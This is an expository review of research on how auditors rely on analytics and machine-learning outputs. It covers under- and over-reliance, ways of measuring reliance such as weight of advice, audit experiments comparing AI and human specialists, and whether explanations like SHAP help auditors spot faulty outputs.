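# Interventions to Calibrate Auditors' Reliance on Analytics and Machine-Learning Outputs

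## What auditors receive from automated tools, and the two ways to misuse it

An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements that ends with the auditor's opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Auditors now do part of this work with software that analyzes the client's data and returns estimates, risk scores and lists of suspect transactions. They can misuse this software by ignoring a sound output or by accepting a faulty one. Accounting researchers have tested several remedies, including explaining how the tool works and rewarding auditors for following up on its results.

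### What an audit is for, and who carries it out

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the investors and lenders who use the accounts can rarely check them. An audit is meant to give these users more confidence in the accounts. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of rules that auditors in many countries follow, sets the goal as "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. This is a high level of assurance but not certainty, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

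A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. If a large retailer miscounts a few boxes of stock, the misstatement is immaterial. But a bank that sets aside $40 million for bad loans when it should set aside $60 million may report a profit when it actually made a loss. When auditors find a material misstatement, they recommend a change to the client's figure, called a proposed adjustment.

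The engagement team carries out a client's audit. In a large firm, junior staff do much of the detailed testing, seniors run the day-to-day work, managers review it, and a partner leads the team and answers for the result. Specialists in tax, valuation or data may join them. Under the UK audit regulator the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), the partner can delegate tasks but stays accountable for them, and must review the papers that record the significant judgments. Some audits also need a review by someone outside the team. IAASA's *Quality Management Explainer Series Supporting Factsheets* (2022) list the Irish audits that need one, including those of all listed companies, and the partner may not date the audit report until that reviewer has finished.

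Regulators inspect a selection of completed audits. In the UK, the FRC publishes the results each year (ICAEW, *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results*, 2025). But according to Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026), the FRC will now make fewer formal inspections and rely more on the firms' own quality systems.

All these layers of review depend on what the first person wrote down. If a second-year staff member clears a software warning with a one-line note, the reviewers above may never look at the warning.

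### Three kinds of output

Audit data analytics is software analysis of client data that finds patterns, anomalies or expected values for use as audit evidence. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of the six largest UK firms found that some of these tools, such as those for testing journal entries and revenue, had been in routine use for several years. Firms were beginning to add machine learning that examines every transaction instead of a sample. According to Board Agenda, the FRC's more recent list of uses also includes summarizing minutes, translating documents and sorting contracts.

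An independent estimate is the tool's own figure for a balance that the client has also estimated. It matters most for complex estimates that depend on judgment and that nobody can check directly, such as a bank's loan-loss allowance. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites a system for evaluating commercial loan grades that KPMG was developing in 2016. Suppose a bank books an allowance of $40 million, and the audit firm's system grades the same loans independently and estimates $52 million. The auditor must decide how much of the $12 million gap to ask the bank to book.

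A risk score places an item on a scale. FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm auditing a listed retailer runs a model over the retailer's journals, the entries that record transactions in the ledger. The model rates how unusual each journal is compared with the others. The firm combines this rating with older pass-or-fail rules, and its staff must decide how much weight to give each test and what total score requires follow-up. A journal that breaks only one rule, or that the model rates as only slightly unusual, can score too low to require follow-up.

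A list of flagged transactions shows the auditor only the items that met some criterion. The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), non-binding guidance from the board that writes the international auditing standards, gives the example of a large garden center. The auditor's tool runs 50 routines over all the journals and flags, for instance, entries made on weekends and amounts ending in 999. The garden center trades on weekends, so weekend entries mean very little there and make the list too long. It closes in December and January, so revenue recorded in those months would be strange and would most deserve a look. The 50 routines would miss it, so the auditor has to write a new one.

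Using an output well means different things for estimates and flags. An auditor can partly accept an estimate by moving some of the way toward it. A flag calls for further work rather than belief, so the auditor has to judge how much effort each one deserves. Many flagged items turn out to be in order (false positives), but checking them wasn't a mistake, since it was the only way to find out.

### Under-reliance and over-reliance

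Appropriate reliance, also called calibrated reliance, means using a tool's output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. In its 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, the FRC distinguishes the risk that a tool produces deficient outputs from the risk that people misuse them. Better software reduces the first risk, but inappropriate reliance falls under the second and can occur even with a very good tool.

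Under-reliance means discounting a correct output. In the bank example, suppose that $52 million is close to the truth. The auditor is unsure of the system, finds the loan officers' explanation plausible, and proposes an adjustment of $3 million. The other $9 million stays in the accounts as a misstatement, even though the firm's software had found it. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found a similar pattern in an experiment in which auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence against the client's figure came from an AI system rather than a human specialist.

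Commerford and colleagues attribute this under-reliance to algorithm aversion, which they define as discounting advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a person. The term is narrower than under-reliance, because an auditor who would discount a human specialist's advice just as heavily is under-relying but not averse to algorithms. In AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of auditors who had developed an analytic themselves pursued a fraud warning, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. Algorithm aversion doesn't easily explain this difference, because both groups were working with software.

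Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong. The IAASB gives the example of an auditor testing the value of a company's lumber. The client's costing system shows costs well above last year's, but the auditor remembers hearing in a team discussion that lumber prices have been falling. The auditor reasons that a highly automated system built for this purpose must be correct, and does not investigate the discrepancy. If the system is wrong, the company's inventory may be overstated. The same reasoning could lead an auditor to accept a wrong figure from the audit firm's own tools. This tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself is usually called automation bias.

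An auditor can also over-rely on a tool by assuming that the items it does not flag are correct. In the retailer case from the FRC, the model flagged some journals because their amounts were uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team checked them and found that the amounts were correct. It then considered whether the other journals with the same description, which the model had passed as normal, were the unusual ones. It checked these and found genuine transactions with wrong descriptions. A team that checked only the flagged journals would have missed any fraud among the others.

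Professional skepticism ought to prevent both kinds of misuse. The US audit regulator's standard, PCAOB *AS 1000* (2024), defines it as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence, which includes considering the auditor's own possible bias as well as management's. Regulators treat it as a key to audit quality, and Hardies and Janssen (2017), in *FAR Research Project*, call it a recurring theme of inspection findings around the world. But telling auditors to be skeptical does not tell them whether to doubt the software or the client. Li's review of the research on these tools, *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey*, warns that an auditor who distrusts the software may end up trusting the client more. More reliance on the software is not always better either. Training that simply raised auditors' trust in automated systems would have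 helped in the bank case but done harm in the lumber case.

### What else pushes auditors one way or the other

Attitudes toward the software are only one of five groups of influences in Li's review. The others are the data that go into the tool, the anomalies that come out, the auditor's frame of mind, and the people and institutions around the audit.

Li argues that more data can make auditors' judgment worse. Data from outside the client look more independent, but the controls over them may be weak. Irrelevant information can also dilute the effect of relevant information. In a 1992 experiment, auditors' assessments of fraud risk became less extreme when the researcher added facts unrelated to fraud. Text such as emails can be interpreted in several ways. Li cites an experiment by Holt and Loraas in which auditors who received this kind of unstructured data judged risk to be higher and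 were more likely to recommend writing inventory down. However, the researchers had assigned the data, and Li suspects that auditors who dislike ambiguity would avoid such material if they had the choice.

Testing every transaction produces far more exceptions than testing a sample, but the audit budget does not grow to match, so someone has to choose which exceptions to pursue. If most of those turn out to be false positives, auditors become less motivated to pursue the next one. Missed items are a more serious danger to audit quality. Li worries about an illusion of completeness, in which auditors feel that nothing is left to find because the tool has gone through everything. This concern is extrapolated from psychology research, where extra information has raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, and is not a finding about auditors. The review's evidence is similarly uneven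 throughout. It noted little audit research on excessive trust in algorithms, and the concern about over-reliance came mainly from regulators and standard-setters.

### Why auditors seldom learn whether they were right

People usually calibrate their trust in a source by seeing how often it proves correct. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but an auditor of a loan-loss allowance may never find out, because there may be no single correct number. According to IAASA's standard, some items carry variability that further auditing cannot remove. The bank will know in a few years which borrowers defaulted, but a poor outcome does not prove that the estimate was poor, because a recession that nobody could have foreseen at the year end may have intervened.

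Feedback on flagged transactions comes sooner, but it is one-sided. An auditor who follows up a flag and finds the item in order knows within days that it was a false alarm. A misstatement that the tool missed or the auditor accepted goes unnoticed until a reviewer or inspector happens to find it, which may never happen. From experience alone, auditors would probably learn a good deal about the tool's false alarms but very little about its misses.

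A clean inspection is weak evidence that auditors were right to follow the software, or right to drop it. Under the IAASA standard, the test of a professional judgment is whether it was competent and fitted the facts known at the time, and the later discovery of a material misstatement does not by itself show that the audit failed. When the FRC questioned the six largest UK firms in 2024, none had formal monitoring to measure how the tools affected audit quality. Their existing monitoring mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing purposes.

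Meanwhile, the client's managers defend their own figure. They know the business better than the auditor does and can explain the figure at length. A human specialist can join the meeting and respond to them, but an auditor with an estimate from software has to defend it alone, perhaps without fully understanding the model. Li adds that auditors who cannot follow a client's advanced computer systems may rely heavily on management's account of them. Managers push back when the tool contradicts their figure, but nobody in the meeting has a reason to question a faulty output that agrees with it.

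The audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the significant judgments in it. Having to write down reasons may encourage thought, but it also favors choices that need no explanation. The IAASB mentions tools for setting the materiality threshold that require an explanation only if the auditor changes the preset percentage. The need to defend a judgment can also discourage auditors from using new tools. Li cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues on a proposed rule that would protect auditors from second-guessing as long as they could defend their judgments as rigorous. The rule was meant to encourage innovative procedures, but it may have strengthened the preference for traditional ones instead.

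### Where an intervention can act

*Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identifies sources of automation bias at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organization. Remedies for auditors fall into roughly the same groups and apply at different stages of the work.

Some interventions change the tool or what appears on its screen. The output can come with an explanation of which features of a loan or journal entry drove the result, or with a statement of how often the tool has been right. Changes to the tool's design or the order of work take effect before the auditor sees the output. They can determine how many items the tool flags, or whether auditors must commit to their own estimate before they see the tool's.

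Other interventions focus on the auditor. Involving auditors in building or steering the tool, before it produces any output, is meant to increase their understanding and sense of ownership of it. Prompts and short exercises just before the task are intended to influence the auditor's frame of mind when reading the evidence.

Accountability, inspection and rewards are part of the auditor's work environment. They change what happens to auditors after a judgment, so they can affect the judgment only if auditors expect them.

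Firms can also take measures that do not depend on changing how individual auditors behave. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists certification, in which the firm itself tests a tool before release, alongside system design, staff education and governance, and human review. Certification can keep a bad tool from reaching the engagement team, but auditors still have to judge whether each output of a tool in use is right for the client.

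## How experiments measure reliance, and what auditors do without an intervention

Reliance is what a person does with a tool's output, whereas trust is an attitude. An auditor may distrust a loan-grading system and still use its figure because nothing better is available before the deadline. Researchers therefore study reliance by looking at decisions, even if they also ask about trust. Most of their measures show how far people follow a tool, and fewer show whether people were right to follow it.

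### How far people follow a tool

In experiments on complex estimates, researchers often measure reliance by the size of the adjustment an auditor proposes. Participants read about a client that has booked one figure while the audit firm's evidence supports another, and then recommend a change. Asking the client to close the whole gap counts as full reliance on the firm's evidence, and proposing no change counts as siding with the client. Auditors make this kind of recommendation in real audits, which is an advantage, but the size of the adjustment depends on more than belief in the evidence. An auditor who accepts the tool's figure may still propose a smaller adjustment to avoid a fight with the client.

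When a risk score or flag does not come with a figure to adjust, researchers can ask auditors how likely the balance is to contain a misstatement, or whether they would follow up. If the rating rises after a warning, the warning had some influence. However, an auditor may rate the risk as high and still do no extra work, because follow-up uses hours from the budget and giving a rating does not.

Psychologists who study advice ask people for an estimate, show them the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. From these three numbers they calculate the weight of advice:

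weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if the person adopts it completely. In the earlier example, the bank booked $40 million and the tool estimated $52 million. Suppose the auditor first estimates $44 million and then settles on $46 million. The auditor has moved $2 million of the $8 million toward the tool's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. But the proposed adjustment is $6 million, which is half of the $12 million gap between the bank and the tool. The auditor looks twice as reliant on the tool by this second measure because it starts from the bank's figure instead of the auditor's first estimate.

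The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. People also sometimes overshoot the advice. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, this happens in about 6% of cases, and researchers commonly reset the value to 1.

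Accounting researchers also use the measure, including Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. For categorical outputs, the nearest equivalent is the switch fraction, or how often people drop their first answer for the tool's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both measures as descriptions of what people do, and appropriate reliance as harder to measure.

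People discount most advice, whatever its source. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible explanations for the discounting: people stay too close to their initial estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Because people discount human advice too, researchers who want to show algorithm aversion need a second group that receives the same advice from a person.

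An average can also hide very different behavior. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean in this research. That mean could result from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while seven ignored it. An audit firm would want to know which happened, because in the second case three auditors in ten would accept a faulty estimate in full.

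Even a complete set of individual weights would not measure the quality of the advice. The auditor who moved from $44 million to $46 million under-relied on the tool if the bank's allowance should be $52 million, but should not have moved at all if it should be $44 million.

### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

To measure calibration, researchers need to know how often people accept the tool's output when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Both rates are needed because an auditor who accepts every output scores 100% on the first.

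Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, see a problem with the simplest version of these rates. If an auditor already considers a journal entry suspicious before the model flags it, the auditor's agreement with the flag doesn't show whether the model had any influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer before showing the model's advice, and leave out the cases in which the person and the model already agree. For a yes-or-no question, four outcomes remain.

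| First answer | Tool's output | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They calculate one rate from the first two rows and another from the last two:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

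relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

They call the two rates together the appropriateness of reliance. A perfect score is 1 on both, but they expect nobody to reach it in practice, because some of a tool's errors are random and leave no pattern to notice.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong half of the time. Among the 100 participants who saw the advice without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Participants therefore switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases when it was right and about 28% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the two rates together suggest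 that participants mostly kept their first answer and that the quality of the advice made hardly any difference.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't begin with an unaided judgment, and that people asked to give one first may cling to it. Auditors working through a list of flagged journals, for example, see the flags from the start. Researchers can still count how many right flags these auditors accept and how many wrong ones they reject, but they can't tell whether a flag changed an auditor's judgment or merely matched it.

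Studies also use the term "over-reliance" differently. Schemmer and colleagues apply it to a single decision, while Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to people who accept more outputs overall than the tool gets right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, includes a scheme in which switching to correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance".

### More reliance and better reliance

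An intervention can make people accept more outputs without making them better at choosing which to accept. For example, if it raises acceptance of right outputs from 60% to 75% and of wrong outputs from 30% to 45%, its value depends on the tool.

| Tool's record | Stage | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 80 of 100 cases | Before | 48 | 14 | 62 |
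| Right in 80 of 100 cases | After | 60 | 11 | 71 |
| Right in 40 of 100 cases | Before | 24 | 42 | 66 |
| Right in 40 of 100 cases | After | 30 | 33 | 63 |

In general, if the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, and people accept a share *a* of its right outputs and a share *w* of its wrong ones:

share of correct decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

The intervention adds 15 points to both *a* and *w*, so it helps when the tool is right more than half the time and harms when the tool is right less than half the time. Researchers who tested it only with the good tool would report a success.

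Participants in this example have not become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates is 30 points before and after. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes, and its index of that ability barely changes, from 0.78 to 0.80. Suppose instead that an intervention raised acceptance of right outputs to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 30%. Correct decisions would rise to 74 with the good tool and to 72 with the poor one, so reliance would improve whichever tool the firm had bought.

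Combining the two rates into one number can mislead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, divides the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. In the example, this ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7, which makes the intervention look harmful even though it produced nine more correct decisions with the good tool. Total accuracy can make an intervention look better than it is, since it can rise just because people accept more advice from a good tool.

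The overall amount of reliance doesn't show whether that reliance is well calibrated, either. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a tool that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten outputs. The person scores 100% if the three rejected outputs were wrong, but 40% if all three were right, even though the acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy in both cases.

Both halves of the worked example have counterparts in real experiments. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. Participants did worse with a poor AI advisor whose quality they didn't know than they would have alone, while a good advisor improved their results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and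 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

Auditing adds two complications. First, rejecting a wrong output guarantees the right answer only when the question is yes-or-no. An auditor who rightly rejects the tool's estimate of $52 million can still accept a client figure of $40 million that is also wrong. Second, the two errors do different amounts of damage. With the good tool, the intervention prevents 12 wrongful rejections and causes 3 wrongful acceptances. If accepting a wrong output does more than four times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the firm is worse off with 71 correct decisions than it was with 62. A difference that large is quite possible if the wrong output is a clean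 result for an account that contains fraud.

### How auditors treat evidence from an AI specialist

Before anyone had run the experiment, it was hard to predict whether auditors would rely too much or too little on AI. Regulators feared over-reliance on technology, but had also criticized auditors for giving human specialists too little weight. Many psychology studies had found algorithm aversion, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argued that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

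Commerford and colleagues put the question to auditors in an experiment published in 2022. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Joe, Commerford and colleagues (2019), describes an earlier version and gives its design and averages in detail. The participants in that version were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Only 4% had worked with AI on an audit.

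Each participant played the senior in charge of auditing a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. The audit firm had graded the bank's commercial loans independently, and its grades implied that the bank's loan-loss allowance was too low and its earnings too high by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the property that secured the loans. Many appraisals were out of date, and both sides agreed that prices had risen since. The firm had examined three price indices to update the values, while the bank had used only the two most aggressive ones. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred to make no adjustment.

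Joe and colleagues told some participants that the firm's grades came from its in-house valuation specialists, and others that they came from its AI system, Amadeus. Both groups saw identical evidence and read that the firm considered the source's predictions "reasonably accurate" and had approved that source for use in audits.

The researchers also varied how the bank updated its property values. In the more structured version, it applied monthly market data to every loan in the same way. In the less structured version, its loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment, drawing on brokers' opinions, comparable sales and local trends. The resulting values and the opportunity for bias were the same in both versions. Even in the structured process, a manager who wanted a better result could change the value of every property by switching one price index.

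The average proposed adjustments in the 2019 version were as follows.

| Source of the firm's evidence | Less structured client process | More structured client process |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.13 million (47 auditors) | $19.81 million (43 auditors) |
| AI system | $19.94 million (45 auditors) | $11.20 million (35 auditors) |

When the bank's process was structured, auditors asked the bank to book 71% of the $28 million if the evidence came from human specialists, and 40% if the same evidence came from the AI system. When the process was less structured, the difference was about $2 million, which could easily be due to chance.

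Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its process was structured, whichever source contradicted it. But this led to clearly smaller adjustments only when the contradicting evidence came from AI. Joe and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion changed how auditors used the client's evidence but not how they perceived it. Managers who want to defend a biased estimate could therefore gain more from an orderly-looking process when the audit firm uses software to challenge the estimate.

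The auditors may not have been reacting only to the fact that the source was a machine. The AI group had more doubts about the source's expertise and thought managers would be harder to convince with its evidence. When Joe and colleagues controlled for perceived expertise and objectivity, the results stayed significant, which they take as support for algorithm aversion. But in that analysis the variation attributable to the source fell by about two-thirds. Much of the discount may therefore have come from doubts about the system's competence, which seem reasonable for people who had almost never used one. However, the auditors gave these ratings after proposing their adjustments, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

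The finding that structure matters more when the evidence comes from AI (a statistical interaction) is also fragile. Of the 199 seniors who completed the study, Joe and colleagues dropped 29 who could not correctly recall where the firm's evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. Without those 29, the interaction had a p-value of 0.02 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With all 199, the p-value was 0.16, which is not statistically significant.

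The exclusions were also uneven. Twelve came from the group with AI evidence and a structured client process, which had the strikingly low average, and three from the group with human specialists and a less structured process. Researchers often drop inattentive participants, but if one group loses a quarter of its members and another almost none, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. Other experiments in the field have the same problem. The check with all 199 responses covered the interaction but not the overall tendency to propose less on AI evidence ($16.13 million on average, against $20.97 million).

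In the 2022 article, Commerford and colleagues report the same tendency, particularly when managers had built their estimate from relatively objective inputs. They compare objective with subjective inputs, whereas in the 2019 version they compared more structured with less structured processes. The dollar averages and p-values above come from the 2019 version, not the published article.

In the 2019 design, the firm's evidence is sound whichever source it comes from, and the case includes hints that the client is biased. A larger adjustment therefore always looks better, even from an auditor who would book any number that Amadeus produced. This means the experiment can detect under-reliance on a good tool but not over-reliance on a bad one. The case also gives no true value for the allowance, so the human specialists' average of $19.81 million shows only how auditors treat the same evidence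 when it comes from people, not what the correct adjustment is.

### Looking for experiments with a faulty tool

Later experiments with auditors, including one by Commerford and Holman, have also compared human and AI specialists. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) published an account of another experiment, on complex estimates. The researchers describe the AI-supported advice as high-quality and count greater openness to it as an improvement. That is fair if the advice is good, but the result can't show whether the auditors would also have become more open to bad advice.

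In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who automate their work with generative AI will feel less motivated and make poorer judgments in a later task. They plan to measure the quality of those judgments directly instead of treating agreement with a tool as success. But the harm they predict comes from lost motivation, so the study would not necessarily show what auditors do when an output is wrong.

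The study closest to the missing test used participants who weren't auditors. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people compared tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports with the values an AI had extracted from them. They could accept each value or flag it as incorrect. Because the tables show the correct values, the researchers could count both the wrong values that participants accepted and the correct ones they flagged. The researchers also varied whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, to see whether early impressions affected later checking.

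A number extracted from a table is much easier to verify than a loan-loss allowance, but researchers could build a similar test into the Heartland case. They could add a version in which Amadeus used an outdated price index and the bank's figure was close to correct. The best adjustment would then be near zero, and an auditor who proposed the full $28 million would be over-relying on Amadeus.

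## Explaining how the tool reached its output

Auditors who don't understand an AI system have some reason to discount it, so an obvious remedy is to explain how it works. The idea is older than machine learning. In 1995, Swinney studied auditors and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. Today's tools can offer several kinds of explanation. These often lead people to follow the tool more, but there is much less evidence that they help people spot its mistakes.

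### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose an audit firm's system puts a hotel owner's chance of defaulting on a bank loan at 16%, and the auditor wants to know why.

The firm could describe the system's method and assumptions, for example that it compares each borrower with past borrowers in the same industry and assumes tourism will recover next year. This description helps the auditor judge whether the approach suits the client, but it is the same for every loan, so it doesn't explain why one loan scored 16% and another 5%.

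To explain a single prediction, a tool can show how much each input contributed to it. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, and measures how far the prediction moves as each input becomes available. The size of the move depends on which inputs were available before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

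contribution of input *i* = sum over every set *S* of other inputs of: [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* plus *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *s* is the number in the set *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction from the inputs in *S* alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Suppose the loan system uses only two inputs.

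| Inputs available | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Late payments only | 10% |
| Property value only | 6% |
| Both | 16% |

Late payments add 6 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so their average contribution is 8. The property value adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4. Adding these contributions to the base value of 4 gives the prediction of 16.

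The contributions would add up even if the prediction were wrong. If someone at the bank had entered the wrong property value, SHAP would still attribute 4 points to it. The auditor would learn that the property value mattered, but would still have to check whether it was correct. For images, the equivalent is a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. The system might report that it would have graded the loan as satisfactory if the borrower had missed one payment instead of three. This is useful to an auditor who suspects that the bank recorded two of those payments late by mistake.

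Finally, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a rationale in ordinary prose. Sometimes it only puts SHAP values or counterfactuals into words. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite a study in which general users found such prose versions more convincing than the original explanations in at least 90% of cases. The prose versions also improved users' understanding of the underlying model's reasoning, but did not change how often users agreed with its decisions.

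In other tools, the language model makes the prediction itself and writes the reasons alongside it. Those reasons may have little to do with what produced the prediction, and they can be persuasive even when the prediction is wrong. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language model investigate simulated payments that a conventional fraud classifier had found hard to judge. Although the language model could consult the classifier's score and SHAP values, it was right in 65.0% of a balanced sample of cases, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. In most cases where the two disagreed, the language model replaced a correct decision with an error, and it gave a coherent rationale for each error.

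### Testing the reasoning, or being persuaded by it

An explanation might improve reliance by letting auditors test the tool's reasoning. In the garden center example, the tool flagged journals posted on a weekend. An auditor who sees that reason and knows the center opens on weekends can dismiss the flag in seconds. If explanations generally work this way, people who see them should accept more of the tool's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones.

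But an explanation might also make any output more persuasive. People may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence and check less carefully. They would then accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones. An experiment in which the tool is always right can't distinguish these two mechanisms, because both would increase reliance.

### A longer memo for audit managers

Commerford and Holman tested explanations on 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience on average. They drew on a psychological theory that people who can't examine evidence closely rely on simple cues, such as whether it comes from a human expert. A fuller explanation should weaken the influence of these cues, so they expected it to raise reliance on an AI system, which auditors tend to discount, and lower reliance on human specialists, whom auditors tend to believe too readily.

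The fictional client, AG Insurance, had set aside $560 million for future claims. The audit firm's specialist estimated $588 million, and the $28 million gap was material. The two sides disagreed about how much people would travel in 2021, after the first year of the pandemic, which mattered because more travel means more car accidents. The client's managers expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level, and the specialist expected it to stay 10% below.

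Every participant read a memo that outlined the calculation, which used a common actuarial technique, and stated the 10% assumption. About half received a version with five supporting points. One was that daily US air travelers had risen from about 109,000 in April 2020 to about 1.2 million in March 2021. Another was that people were avoiding public transport and using private vehicles more. The memo came from either the firm's valuation group or its AI system, and the wording was otherwise identical. The managers then proposed these average adjustments.

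| Source of the estimate | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.20 million (23 managers) | $15.74 million (24 managers) |
| AI system | $12.76 million (23 managers) | $16.66 million (28 managers) |

With the brief memo, managers proposed adjustments that were $6.44 million smaller when the estimate came from the AI system than when it came from human specialists, but this gap disappeared with the detailed memo. The detailed memo did not raise adjustments overall, which averaged $16.24 million with it and $15.98 million without it, because the increase for the AI system and the decrease for human specialists almost canceled out.

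Commerford and Holman's strongest statistical evidence is for the part of their result least related to explanations. Their main test was a planned contrast, a comparison with weights fixed in advance, and it was significant (p = 0.04). But it gave both detailed-memo groups a weight of zero, so in effect it compared the AI system with human specialists when the memo was brief. The group averages also closely fitted the predicted pattern. Tests of the added detail itself gave weaker results. The one-tailed p-values were 0.10 for the $3.90 million rise for the AI system, 0.13 for the $3.46 million fall for human specialists, and 0.05 for the interaction between detail and source. The finding that explanations increase reliance on AI is therefore suggestive at best.

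The five extra points in the experiment's explanation were arguments for the firm's figure, based on travel and the economy. Managers who read them learned nothing more about how the AI system worked. A firm that wanted to apply the result would have its system list the evidence behind an assumption rather than explain how the model works.

Some of the results suggest that managers weighed these arguments. If detail had only made the memo more persuasive, adjustments should have risen for human specialists too, but if anything they fell. Managers who received the detailed memo also took longer, reported understanding the process better, and used more question words such as "how" and "what" when justifying their adjustments. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level, even on one-tailed tests, and a longer memo takes longer to read anyway.

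Another result suggests that the source still influenced how managers read the memo. Managers who received the detailed version rated identical assumptions as more subjective when they came from human specialists (an average of 5.63 out of 7) than when they came from the AI system (4.29). The detail also increased managers' agreement with the AI system's assumptions, and those who agreed more proposed larger adjustments. But the managers gave these ratings only after choosing an adjustment, as the seniors in the Heartland experiment had.

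This case also had no version in which the firm's estimate was faulty. The two figures were based on competing forecasts of how people would travel, and the same detailed memo might have made managers just as willing to accept a bad forecast.

### Explanations for advice that is sometimes wrong

Researchers outside auditing have run experiments with faulty advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI model, whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The model was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was wrong half the time. About half the participants saw a SHAP chart with each recommendation. On average over the 12 cases, participants followed the advice from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

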